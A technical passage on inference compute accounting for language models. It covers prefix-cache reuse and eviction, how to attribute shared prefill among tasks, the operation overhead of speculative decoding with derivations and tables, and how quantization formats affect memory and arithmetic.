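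Hit rates also count all tokens equally, although later ones take more computation. In the running example, a block at the end of the final context takes 1.9 times as many operations as one at the beginning. Liu and colleagues therefore tried evicting the blocks that took little computation to recreate. On one service's traffic, with a small cache of 24 gibibytes, this saved 64 percent of the prefill computation, compared with 53 percent for evicting the least recently used blocks.

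### Cheaper in time or in operations?

In Zhang's experiments on Qwen3-4B, reusing the cache was 8.6 times faster than prefill for a 255-token document and 49.7 times faster for one of 3,774 tokens. Zhang calls this a saving in compute, but the figures are based on running times on an Apple M1 Pro chip. They compare a full prefill with a single continuation step on a cache already in memory.

The gap is far larger in operations than in time. Prefilling the longer document takes 3,774 token passes and 14.71 seconds, while the continuation step takes one pass and 0.296 seconds. The time ratio of about 50 understates the FLOP ratio by a factor of about 75, because single-token steps leave most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A real question has more than one token, so the saving per request would be smaller in both time and operations.

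### Pauses, prices and other people's traffic

The stack has to process whatever part of a prompt is not in the cache when it serves the request. The FLOPs executed for two identical prompts to the same model can therefore differ greatly, for reasons neither user can see.

How much computation caching removes depends partly on the expiry time the provider chooses. Zhu and colleagues calculated the effect of different expiry times on the calls in their logs, assuming that a call misses the cache completely if the pause before it exceeds the limit and hits completely otherwise.

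| Cache lifetime | Hit rate | Tokens prefilled per new token | Memory for idle sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 18.9 | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 7.4 | about 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 1.8 | 5.07 |

The developers type the same messages in every row, yet the amount of prefill varies by a factor of ten.

How long it makes sense to keep a cache depends on prices. Ray and colleagues compare the costs of storing and recomputing a cache for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At Amazon's prices, storing is cheaper if the cache is reused within a day, but recomputing is cheaper if it is reused after a month. At Microsoft's prices, storing is still cheaper after a month. If disks became more expensive, a provider that minimizes its costs would recompute more caches and so perform more operations for the same request. Even a cache stored far away can be faster to fetch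 than to recompute. Ray and colleagues estimate that sending the 1-gigabyte cache for 100,000 tokens over a fast internet link takes 0.8 seconds, while recomputing it on eight NVIDIA B200 chips takes about 15 seconds.

Other users' requests also affect how much computation caching removes. Alikhani and colleagues point out that while a request waits in the queue, the requests ahead of it may fill the memory and evict its prefix. *HAServe* (2026) likewise finds that reuse depends jointly on the order in which requests are served and on what the stack retains. Serving the requests with the longest cached prefix first gives the most reuse, but it can leave another customer waiting indefinitely. Taking customers in turn avoids that but misses chances to share a prefix. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) describes both problems.

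Large services run many copies of a model, each with its own cache. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the router picks the few least busy copies and then chooses the one likely to have most of the prompt in its cache. A heavy user's requests mostly stayed on one copy when traffic was light, but the router spread them over many copies when traffic was heavy, and each copy had to build its own cache of similar text. These duplicates take up space that could have held other users' prefixes, so heavy traffic can raise the FLOPs used for those users' requests even if the requests themselves haven't changed.

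*KVCompass* (2026) replays six production traces across 16 regions of North America and finds that 10 to 78 percent of reusable prefixes are available only in another region when a request arrives. The traces did not record where users were, so the paper assigned them to regions in proportion to population. The result therefore shows that the location of a cache can matter, but it is weaker evidence of how much location matters today.

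### Reuse without a matching prefix

Prefix caching requires an exact match from the start of the prompt, so it can't reuse the computation for a lot of repeated text. If thousands of users ask about the same report, but each prompt has a different conversation before the report, the model has to process the report each time.

*KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) extended vLLM to store each document's keys and values separately and reuse them wherever the document appears. Keys contain information about a token's position, so the system adjusts them to the new position, which takes little computation. It does not recompute how the document's tokens attend to the text before them, so the result differs from a normal prefill by more than rounding error.

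The potential saving is large. One test used 2,500 requests, in which some documents were much more popular than others and 80 percent of prompts began with their own timestamp. With 30 gigabytes of storage, the system had a hit rate of 63.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for ordinary prefix caching. A terabyte of storage raised the rate for prefix caching to only 17.9 percent. The timestamps make this an unusually hard case for prefix caching.

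Whether the answers get worse depends on the task. Ikeda and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on several sets of questions and scored how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question set | Normal prefill | Reused document caches | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (one document) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
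| MuSiQue (several documents) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several documents) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Processing each document separately causes no measurable loss when the prompt contains only one. When it contains several, the model often has to connect a fact in one document with a fact in another. Attention would normally have worked information from the first document into the model's representation of the second. With separate processing, only the question and the answer can draw on both.

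Some methods recompute part of the text to fix this. CacheBlend, which Zhang describes, reprocesses the small fraction of tokens whose attention the missing text affects most. This uses some of the saved operations to recover most of the quality. At best, all these methods match full computation on the tasks where someone has tested them.

They also create a privacy problem that exact-prefix reuse avoids. If the stack computes a document's cache after one user's private text, the document's keys and values contain traces of that text, which later users would receive. Ikeda and colleagues prevent this by processing each document in a separate request with no user content, which requires an extra prefill.

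### Stored answers

A serving system can also store finished replies. If someone sends exactly the same prompt again, the system returns the stored reply without running the model.

Exact repeats are rare in free conversation, so an operator may want to match questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing. This requires a small model to turn each question into a list of numbers for comparison. A model with 100 million parameters uses about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on a 200-token question, less than a third of what the example model uses to process one token.

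At temperature zero, on a stack that gives bit-identical results, the stored reply is exactly what the model would write again. With random sampling, it is one of the replies the model might have given, but everyone who sends that prompt now gets the same one. A user who asks ten times to see how much the answers vary would wrongly conclude that they don't. A cache that matches prompts by meaning may also return the answer to a slightly different question. For agents, a stored answer can be out of date. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, yesterday's reply may be wrong today even though the prompt is identical.

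When the cache works, a task that once took 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs takes almost none. That near-zero count is accurate for today's electricity use, but it understates the computation behind the answer.

### Which task should pay for shared work?

Suppose 100 users start an agent task like the running example within a few minutes of each other. Their prompts share the same first 10,000 tokens, then diverge. With full reuse, the stack processes the shared tokens once, for 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and the other 38,500 tokens separately for each task. Excluding attention, the total is 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which can be divided among the tasks in several ways.

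| Who pays for a cached token | First task | Each later task | Sum of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task that uses it first | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| All tasks that use it, in equal shares | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Every task that uses it, in full | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Every call that uses it, in full | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

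Charging the first user for the shared prefill matches what the hardware did and when. The operator can calculate the charge immediately, and the charges add up to the true total. But two users with identical tasks get different counts if one arrives a second earlier. Users can also lower their own counts by getting the prefill done under another task's name, which is a problem for a cap.

Dividing the computation for a cached block equally among the requests that contain it removes the advantage of arriving late. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) derives equal shares for energy from the Shapley value, a standard game theory method for dividing a shared total. The method averages the energy each request adds over every order in which the requests could have arrived. In each order, the first request that contains a block is assigned all the energy used to compute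 it. If n requests contain the block, each comes first among them in one nth of the orders, so each is assigned one nth of that energy.

The paper also shows that prefix caching saved 5 to 25 percent of the energy used for a group of eight requests to a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. A rule that counts cached tokens as newly computed would miss this saving.

The operator can't calculate equal shares until the cache expires and the number of tasks that used it is final. Until then, a finished task's FLOP count could keep falling as more tasks use the cache. Users also can't check the result without seeing other people's requests.

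Counting every use in full lets the user calculate the total from their own log, and the total doesn't change with pauses, routing or other people's traffic. However, it exceeds the computation the hardware performed. In this example, the total is 26 percent too high if uses are counted once per task, and 15 times too high if the entire prompt is counted for every call. An agent that splits its work into many short calls would then appear to use much more computation than one that makes a few long calls, even if the stack performed nearly the same operations for both.

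A bill is a poor guide to the number of operations behind it, because the price of a cached token also has to cover memory and the provider's margin. In the price list that Zhu and colleagues used, processing a million input tokens with Claude Opus cost $5.00 without caching and $6.25 if the provider also wrote them to the cache. Reading them back cost $0.50 each time. Because agents reread their context at every call, cache reads made up 59.5 percent of the estimated cost of all the sessions in the logs, although the cached tokens needed no new passes through the model.

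## Why does speculative decoding use more operations for the same output?

Speculative decoding uses extra operations to produce the same text sooner. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large target model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. Each rejected guess uses a token pass of the target model but adds nothing to the reply. In the 20-call agent task, the textbook version of the method adds about 13 percent to the fully cached total. A recent system built for speed would nearly double that total.

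### One round, step by step

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe an algorithm that repeats the same round until the reply is complete:

1. The draft model writes g tokens, one after another. The stack keeps the probabilities from which it drew each one.
2. The target model processes all g guesses in a single forward pass. It can do so in parallel, as in prefill. The pass gives the target model's own probabilities for each guessed position and for the position after the last guess.
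3. The stack goes through the guesses from left to right. If the target model gives a guessed token at least as high a probability as the draft model did, the stack keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability p/q, where p is the target model's probability and q the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones, which continue a text that no longer exists.
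4. The stack draws one more token. If it kept every guess, it uses the target model's probabilities for the next position. After a rejection, it uses an adjusted distribution: it subtracts the draft model's probabilities from the target model's, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Each round produces between 1 and g + 1 tokens, so the target model never needs more forward passes than in ordinary decoding. In one example from the paper, a 97-million-parameter model generated a 38-token sentence in nine passes, using guesses from a 6-million-parameter model.

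### Proof with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "The". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the target model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

The draft model proposes "Paris" 60 percent of the time, and the stack always keeps it because 0.9 is more than 0.6. The draft model proposes "The" 40 percent of the time. The stack keeps it with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so "The" comes out 10 percent of the time, as it should. The other 30 percent of the time, the stack rejects "The" and draws from the adjusted distribution. The differences are 0.3 for "Paris" and −0.3 for "The", so after rescaling "Paris" has probability 1. In total, "Paris" comes out 60 + 30 = 90 percent of the time.

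The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the target model's probability for "Paris" and q the draft model's, and let p be greater than q. (If it is smaller, swap the two tokens. If the two are equal, the stack never rejects anything.)

- The stack keeps every "Paris" that the draft model proposes, which contributes q.
- It keeps "The" with probability (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1 − p, which is the target model's probability for "The".
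- It rejects "The" with the remaining probability, (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q, and every rejection produces "Paris".

"Paris" therefore has probability q + (p − q) = p. With a larger vocabulary, kept guesses give each token the smaller of its draft-model and target-model probabilities, and the draws after a rejection add any amount by which the target model's probability is higher. This holds at every position, given the text before it, so whole replies also have the same probabilities as under the target model alone.

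Without the adjustment in step 4, the stack would draw from the target model's ordinary probabilities after a rejection, and "Paris" would come out 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 87 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

The acceptance rate in this example is 60 + 10 = 70 percent, which is the overlap between the two distributions. A better draft model has a distribution that overlaps more with the target model's, so less computation is wasted on rejected tokens. Even a poor draft model leaves the output distribution unchanged.

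Other acceptance rules also preserve the target model's output distribution, but they can use a different number of operations with the same pair of models. *ReAnchor* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the stack draws a token from the target model at each position and keeps the draft model's guesses until one doesn't match. This preserves the distribution because every output token is the target model's own draw. But if the draft model also draws at random, the two models' tokens match only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of the time in the example above.

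### Deriving the operation count

Let a be the acceptance rate, meaning the probability that the stack keeps a guess if it has kept all the guesses before it. Leviathan and colleagues assume that a is the same at every position. A round always produces one token. It produces a second if the stack keeps the first guess (probability a), a third if it keeps the first two (a²), and so on:

tokens per round = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

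To produce them, the target model processes g + 1 tokens: the g guesses and the last token of the text so far, which it has to process in ordinary decoding too. The draft model makes g token passes, each costing a fraction c of a target pass. The round therefore costs gc + g + 1 target passes. Ordinary decoding costs one pass per token, so the number of operations grows by the factor

(1 − a)(gc + g + 1) / (1 − a^(g+1)).

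With a = 0.8, g = 5 and a draft model so small that its operations are negligible, a round produces 3.69 tokens on average and uses as many operations as six single-token passes of the target model. That is 6/3.69 = 1.63 times the operations of ordinary decoding. If checking six tokens takes no longer than writing one, the text arrives 3.69 times as fast.

With c = 0.05, the round uses as many operations as 6.25 passes, and the factor is 1.69. The speedup also falls, but it depends on how long a draft pass takes rather than how many operations it uses. If the draft model also takes 5 percent of the target model's time per pass, the speedup is 3.69/1.25 = 2.95.

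The paper gives the factor for several combinations, with a free draft model.

| Acceptance rate | Guesses per round | Operations | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.53× | 1.96× |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.58× | 2.53× |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.23× | 2.44× |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.63× | 3.69× |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.11× | 2.71× |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.60× | 6.86× |

The factor can't fall below 1, because a round never produces more tokens than the target model processes. A draft length of zero therefore minimizes operations.

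One forward pass over six tokens performs six times the matrix arithmetic of a pass over one, since the tokens share only the reading of the parameters. A more recent paper, *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026), appears to contradict the finding that speculative decoding uses more operations. It counts a round as 2(M + gN) FLOPs, where M is the size of the target model and N that of the draft model. This includes the target model's operations for only one token, however many it checks. With a = 0.8 and g = 5, the formula would give about a quarter of the operations of ordinary decoding. It is a reasonable estimate of running time when memory is the bottleneck, and the paper also compares its predictions with measured times, but it doesn't give tokens per FLOP.

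### The running example

With ordinary decoding and full reuse of caches, the 10,000 generated tokens of the agent task account for 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of the 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The rest goes to processing the prompts and tool results, which speculative decoding doesn't affect because those tokens are already known.

At a factor of 1.63, the generated tokens take 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and the total rises by 13 percent to 7.7 × 10¹⁵. The stack needs about 2,711 rounds, in which the target model processes about 16,260 tokens and the stack discards about 6,260 of them. Processing the rejected tokens also requires attention operations. With attention included, the total rises by 14 percent, from 9.9 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10¹⁶.

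A draft model with c = 0.05 would have 3.5 billion parameters, and its guesses would bring the total to just under 7.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The formula omits the operations the draft model uses to process the prompts and tool results, which it needs to make useful guesses. Those 38,500 tokens add another 0.3 × 10¹⁵, for a total of 8.0 × 10¹⁵.

The relative increase depends heavily on caching. If the stack reprocesses the history at every call, the task takes 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and the discarded guesses add only about 1 percent.

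Memory traffic falls even though operations increase, because the stack makes fewer forward passes through the 70-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits, that model takes up 140 gigabytes, so writing 10,000 tokens one at a time for a single user means reading 1,400 terabytes of weights. With 2,711 rounds, the total is 380 terabytes, or about 470 including the 3.5-billion-parameter draft model's five passes per round. The stack performs 1.69 times the operations but reads about a third of the bytes. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reads of the target model's KV cache shrink in the same way, since the model reads it once per round.

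Speculative decoding can reduce memory traffic even when the draft model is as large as the target. *Precision on Demand* (2026) replays text from a small local model that drafts with fewer bits per parameter and checks at full precision. With four guesses per round, the model produces an average of 4.58 tokens and reads 15.5 percent fewer bytes per token than it would without drafting. Each round takes nine token passes, four at reduced precision and five at full precision, which is almost two passes per token instead of one.

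### Acceptance rates in practice

An acceptance rate of 0.8 is somewhat optimistic for a 70-billion-parameter model. Leviathan and colleagues found rates between about 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models about a hundred times smaller than the target. For LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, the rate was 0.57 to 0.61 with a draft model of 100 million parameters and about 0.75 with one of 8 billion. Even a simple table of how often one word follows another reached 0.2 on English-to-German translation.

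Bozorgkhoo and Molybog estimated acceptance rates for many current pairs of draft and target models. For Llama-3-70B, the rates range from 0.60 with a 125-million-parameter draft model to 0.74 with a 3-billion-parameter one. These draft models came from other model families, and a smaller Llama might do better. At a rate of 0.7 with five guesses, the number of operations doubles, and the total for the agent task is 8.2 × 10¹⁵. A provider would probably use fewer guesses at that rate.

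A larger draft model has a higher acceptance rate but can give a smaller speedup. On the translation task at temperature zero, Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter T5 model 3.4-fold with a 77-million-parameter draft model, which had an acceptance rate of 0.75. An 800-million-parameter draft model raised the rate to 0.82, but the speedup fell to 1.7-fold because the larger draft model was slower.

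"Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding" reports running times rather than operations, but we can put its settings into the formula. With the smallest draft model and seven guesses, decoding is 3.4 times faster but uses about 2.2 times the operations of ordinary decoding. With random sampling, the acceptance rate drops to 0.62, and decoding is 2.6 times faster with about 3.1 times the operations. Changing the temperature therefore changes the number of operations per token in speculative decoding, although it has no effect on that number in ordinary decoding.

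### More operations and less speed

Speculative decoding saves time only if the draft model is much faster than the target model and checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one. Chordiya tested five pairs of models on a laptop, and speculation slowed three of them to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.52 times their normal speed.

In the slowest pair, a draft pass took 18.0 milliseconds, while the target model took only 13.6 to generate a token, so speculative decoding couldn't save time at any acceptance rate. The draft model had a third as many parameters as the target, but it ran in a different program with more overhead per step.

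In all three slow pairs, checking was also slow because the software running the quantized target model processed small groups of tokens one at a time and reread the parameters for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model took 165 milliseconds to check five tokens and about 43 to write one. With four guesses per check and the 40 percent acceptance rate that Chordiya reports, the pair with this model performed about twice as many operations as ordinary decoding and ran at half the speed.

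The best pair combined a 3-billion-parameter target model with a half-billion-parameter draft model. It checked tokens in parallel and ran faster. Each round produces the accepted guesses plus one more token, so we can calculate how many tokens the target model processed for each token it produced.

| Guesses per round | Share of guesses accepted | Tokens checked per token produced | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
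| 1 | 69.7% | 1.18 | 1.34× |
| 2 | 60.2% | 1.36 | 1.55× |
| 4 | 42.1% | 1.86 | 1.52× |
| 6 | 37.8% | 2.14 | 1.61× |
| 8 | 25.6% | 2.95 | 1.27× |
| 12 | 22.8% | 3.48 | 1.14× |

The differences in speed between two and six guesses are within the noise, but the number of operations differs by more than half. A provider that picked six for its slightly higher speed would do many more operations for no measurable gain.

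In a longer run with four guesses per round, the same pair of models produced 2,917 tokens in 1,084 rounds. The target model checked five tokens per round, which is again 1.86 tokens checked for each token produced. Including the draft model's operations, at a sixth of the target's size, brings the total to 2.1 times the operations of ordinary decoding.

In the formula, a is the chance that a guess is accepted once the earlier ones have passed. The acceptance shares in the table are lower because they also count every guess after a rejection as a failure, although the stack never considered it. The stack kept the first guess in 66.4 percent of rounds, the first two in 48.0 percent and the first three in 34.8 percent, so each of these guesses had a chance of about 70 percent once the earlier ones had passed. With a = 0.7, the formula gives 2.8 tokens per round, close to the measured 2.7. Chordiya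 instead uses the overall share of 43 percent from the longer run, gets 1.7 tokens, and attributes the gap to acceptance falling at later positions. Anyone who estimates FLOPs from a published acceptance rate needs to know which of the two rates it is.

### Newer systems guess more

In the original algorithm, the draft model sits idle while the target model checks its guesses. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) run the draft model on a separate chip so that it can work during the check. It predicts likely outcomes of the check (how many guesses will be accepted and which token will follow them) and generates a continuation for each. If one of the predictions is right, the next set of guesses is ready immediately. Otherwise, the system falls back on a slower or cruder way of guessing.

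Nearly all of these continuations go unused. With g guesses per round and F candidates for the token that follows, the draft model writes g(g + 1)F tokens per round instead of g. For example, if g = 5 and F = 4, the check can stop at six places with four candidates for each, so the draft model writes 24 continuations of five tokens, or 120 tokens instead of 5. With a draft model of 1 billion parameters and a target model of 70 billion, writing those 120 tokens takes as many operations as 1.7 target passes. The target model still does six passes, so the round uses about 27 percent more operations than in ordinary speculative decoding.

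With these two model sizes, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 55 tokens per second without speculation, 162 with their version of the ordinary method and 256 with the new one. The new method used five H100 chips instead of four, but it was still faster per chip. It was about 30 percent faster on average than the best-tuned rival software.

With many users in a batch, at least one wrong prediction is almost certain, and the whole batch then has to wait for the fallback. In tests, the best fallback for large batches was to send the target model random tokens, because making better guesses would take too long. The target model then runs a full set of checks on tokens that have almost no chance of being right.

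Speculative decoding can also give the target model several candidate tokens for each position. The guesses then form a tree, and only one path through it can become the reply, so the operations spent checking most of the guesses are wasted. In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents search for ways to speed up speculative decoding on current models, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B. They report that a tree adds little time for a single user. On an H100, the matrix multiplications took 17.88 milliseconds for one token and 18.58 for 64, so 64 times the arithmetic took only 4 percent more time.

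The released software for this model checks a single chain of eight positions and produces 4.65 tokens per pass, so the target model processes about 1.7 tokens for each one it produces. With a tree of 32 guesses, the target model produced 6.16 tokens per pass and checked 5.2 guesses for each token produced. The fastest version first checks a tree at reduced precision, then makes new guesses from the end of the best path and checks everything again at full precision. It averaged 13.08 tokens per full-precision pass. If both trees have 32 guesses, that pass checks 64 guesses, or 4.9 for each token produced. This version generated 416 tokens per second, compared with 184 for the released software and 50 without speculation.

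If the stack in the running example also checked 5.2 tokens for each one it produced, the task would take 1.27 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, nearly twice the total without speculation. The ratio of checked to produced tokens may well keep growing, because faster chips and better memory systems can leave arithmetic capacity idle, which gives developers a reason to guess more tokens.

Some text is also easier to guess. The released software produced 5.82 tokens per pass on school maths problems and 3.84 in open-ended chat, so the target model checked about 1.4 tokens for each token of maths it produced and 2.1 for each token of chat. Decoding one reply can therefore use about 50% more operations than decoding another of the same length from the same model, because its text is less predictable.

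### Why the cost changes with the hour

Checking extra tokens adds almost no time only while arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. By the earlier estimate, ordinary decoding needs about 295 users to keep an H100 fully busy. With five guesses per user, each step processes six tokens per user, so about 49 users are enough. Beyond that point, each rejected guess takes time that could have gone to producing output. Running time on a fully busy chip is proportional to operations, so a stack that performs 1.63 times the operations for the same output produces only 61 percent as much text in the same time.

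Measured gains from speculation also shrink as load rises. *Nightjar* (2025) reports that three guesses raised throughput by 15.5 percent at 15 queries per second. At 25 queries per second, two guesses worked better than three, and at still higher loads it was best not to guess. In tests by Li and colleagues, the released software's speedup over ordinary decoding fell from 3.40 times with one request to 1.89 times with 24. On another model, Gemma-4-12B, speculation under load ran at 0.68 times the speed of ordinary decoding. *Exstill* (2026) describes an additional problem for mixture-of-experts models, in which each checked token may need experts that the stack would not otherwise have loaded.

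A draft length tuned for a single user is therefore usually too long for a busy server, as *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) also concludes. *TableTune* (2026) finds that no fixed length is best at every load and uses tables in vLLM to set the length based on the number of requests currently running.

*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) gives an explicit rule for choosing the number of guesses. With N requests in progress, each gets 8/N − 1 guesses, rounded down, and never more than four. The paper's models send each token through the same layers several times, but the rule would work for other models too. Always using four guesses gave 1.52 times the normal throughput with one request but only 0.75 times with 32. The rule kept the gain at low load and avoided the loss at high load.

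If the stack in the running example followed this rule, with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a draft model that used negligible compute, the total number of operations would depend on how many other people were using the server.

| Requests in progress | Guesses per request | Tokens checked per token produced | FLOPs for the agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.49 | 7.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 3 | 1.36 | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ |
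| 4 | 1 | 1.11 | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8 or more | 0 | 1 | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |

So the task takes more operations at three in the morning, when traffic is light, than at three in the afternoon, and the user gets the answer sooner. With caching, heavy traffic can increase the operations instead, because a user's prefix may be evicted and have to be recomputed.

The range is wider for systems that guess more aggressively. With 24 requests in progress, the batched system of Li and colleagues makes 192 guesses per pass, an average of eight per request, and produces between 5.2 and 5.6 tokens per request. It therefore checks about 1.5 tokens for each one it produces, while the single-user system checks about five. For the agent task, these ratios correspond to 7.5 × 10¹⁵ and roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The two systems differ in number format as well as load, but the agents did try larger trees under load and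 found that they slowed the server down.

The operation count for a request depends on what the other requests in the batch are like, as well as how many there are. Li and colleagues give the shared guesses to the requests that seem most predictable, and *Hybrid Spark* (2026) gives each checking slot to the guess most likely to be accepted. A user whose text is hard to predict therefore gets fewer guesses when the other users' text is easy to predict. *FASER* (2026) sets the number of guesses for each request based on its past acceptance and the current batch. Some serving stacks need the same number of guesses for every request in a batch. According to *PolyGraph* (2026), they use the largest number set for any request. If one request is set to eight guesses and another to two, the target model processes eight for both.

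### What the token count leaves out

At the end of each round, the algorithm returns only the guesses it accepted and the one token it sampled itself. The inference software also deletes the keys and values of rejected tokens, because later tokens must not attend to them. Rejected guesses therefore never reach the user or become part of the next call's prompt.

In the running example, the log records 10,000 generated tokens whether the target model processed 10,000, 16,260 or 52,000 tokens to produce them. Model FLOPs calculated from the log are therefore the same in all three cases, and only the executed FLOPs differ. To estimate the executed FLOPs, a user would need the draft model's size, the number of guesses per round and the acceptance rate, which the user can't determine from the text. A user might notice several tokens arriving at once, but wouldn't see the rejected guesses.

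## Do quantization and distillation reduce the operations or change the model?

Quantization leaves the number of multiplications and additions per token almost unchanged. It uses numbers with fewer bits, which makes each operation less demanding but also changes the model slightly. Distillation reduces the number of operations by replacing the model with a smaller one that computes a different function. An 8-billion-parameter student would complete the 20-call agent task in 7.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs instead of 6.8 × 10¹⁵, provided it succeeds at the first attempt with the same number of tokens.

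### Quantizing four weights by hand

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Developers usually train large models in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. The common 8-bit formats are INT8, which holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and FP8, a very low-precision floating-point format. At 4 bits, INT4 holds the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and FP4 holds 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

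A model's weights (the parameters in its matrices) rarely fall on these values, so quantization divides them by a scale, rounds the results and stores the scale with the rounded values. For example, a row might hold the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. For INT4, a scale of 0.1 turns −0.70 into −7. MXFP4, an FP4 format, only allows powers of two as scales, and its standard rule gives a scale of 0.125 for this row.

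| Weight | INT4 value | Restored (× 0.1) | FP4 value | Restored (× 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 | −6 | −0.75 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

Multiplying the row by 2, 1, −1 and 3 and adding the products gives −0.67 with the original weights, −0.80 with the INT4 weights and −0.6875 with the FP4 weights. The FP4 result is this close to the original partly by luck. All three versions take four multiplications and four additions, and the quantized ones need one more multiplication at the end to apply the scale.

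*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for integer formats. The rule adds a constant to each rounded value, which helps when the weights are not centred on zero.

One large weight can make the other weights in its row much less accurate. If the second weight were −7.0, the INT4 scale would have to be 1, and the other three weights would round to zero. Quantized models therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight in total. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16, or 4.5 bits per weight.

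Storing the 70-billion-parameter model's weights in fewer bits reduces the data read at each decoding step. The times below are scaled from the earlier estimate of 10.3 milliseconds for two H100s reading 8-bit weights.

| Format | Size of the weights | Time to read them once | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 140 GB | 21 ms | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| INT8 or FP8 | 70 GB | 10 ms | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
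| NVFP4 | 39 GB | 5.8 ms | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| MXFP4 | 37 GB | 5.5 ms | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

### Short weights, long arithmetic

A matrix multiplication combines weights with activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a token. Weight-only quantization stores only the weights in fewer bits. The chip reads each weight from memory as 4 bits, expands it to 16 bits and multiplies at the ordinary 16-bit speed. This reduces memory traffic, which speeds up decoding when the chip serves only a few users at a time. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic in prefill.

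If a program performs the expansion by multiplying every weight by its scale, it adds 70 billion operations to each pass through the example model. When a single user decodes, each pass produces one token, which itself takes 140 billion operations. Over the 10,000 tokens written in the agent task, the extra operations add up to 7 × 10¹⁴, or 10 percent of the task's total. With 64 users in a batch, the same expansion serves 64 tokens and adds less than 1 percent. A program can avoid most of this work by adding up the products for a group of weights before applying the scale. Two stacks running the same 4-bit file can therefore differ in executed FLOPs by several percent.

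Speeding up the arithmetic itself requires quantizing the activations as well as the weights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply in FP4 only when both inputs are 4-bit, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models. Its developers compared versions of their 375-billion-parameter model that had the same 4-bit weights but different activation precision. All the versions saved the same amount of memory. The developers released the one with 4-bit activations, accepting a loss of 0.74 points on a three-benchmark average for faster arithmetic.

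Quantizing a model to 8 bits can speed up its arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. In *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) count 2 × M × K × N operations for multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix in 8 bits, the same as in 16 bits. An H100 is rated at 1,990 trillion operations per second in FP8, twice its 16-bit speed.

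Energy per operation also falls. In their best H100 test, Kim and colleagues measured 1,168 trillion FP8 operations per second at 690 watts, or 1.7 trillion per joule. At the same power, 16-bit arithmetic would perform only 1.4 trillion per joule even at its full rated speed, which real programs don't reach.

The label "8-bit" describes only the inputs. According to Kim and colleagues, the H100 keeps the running sum of an FP8 multiplication in 14 bits, and software sometimes moves partial sums to other units for more precision. Intel's Gaudi 2 chip always adds in 32 bits. Anyone who weights an operation count by precision therefore has to specify whether the weights use the width of the inputs or that of the sum.

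### The same file without floating-point operations

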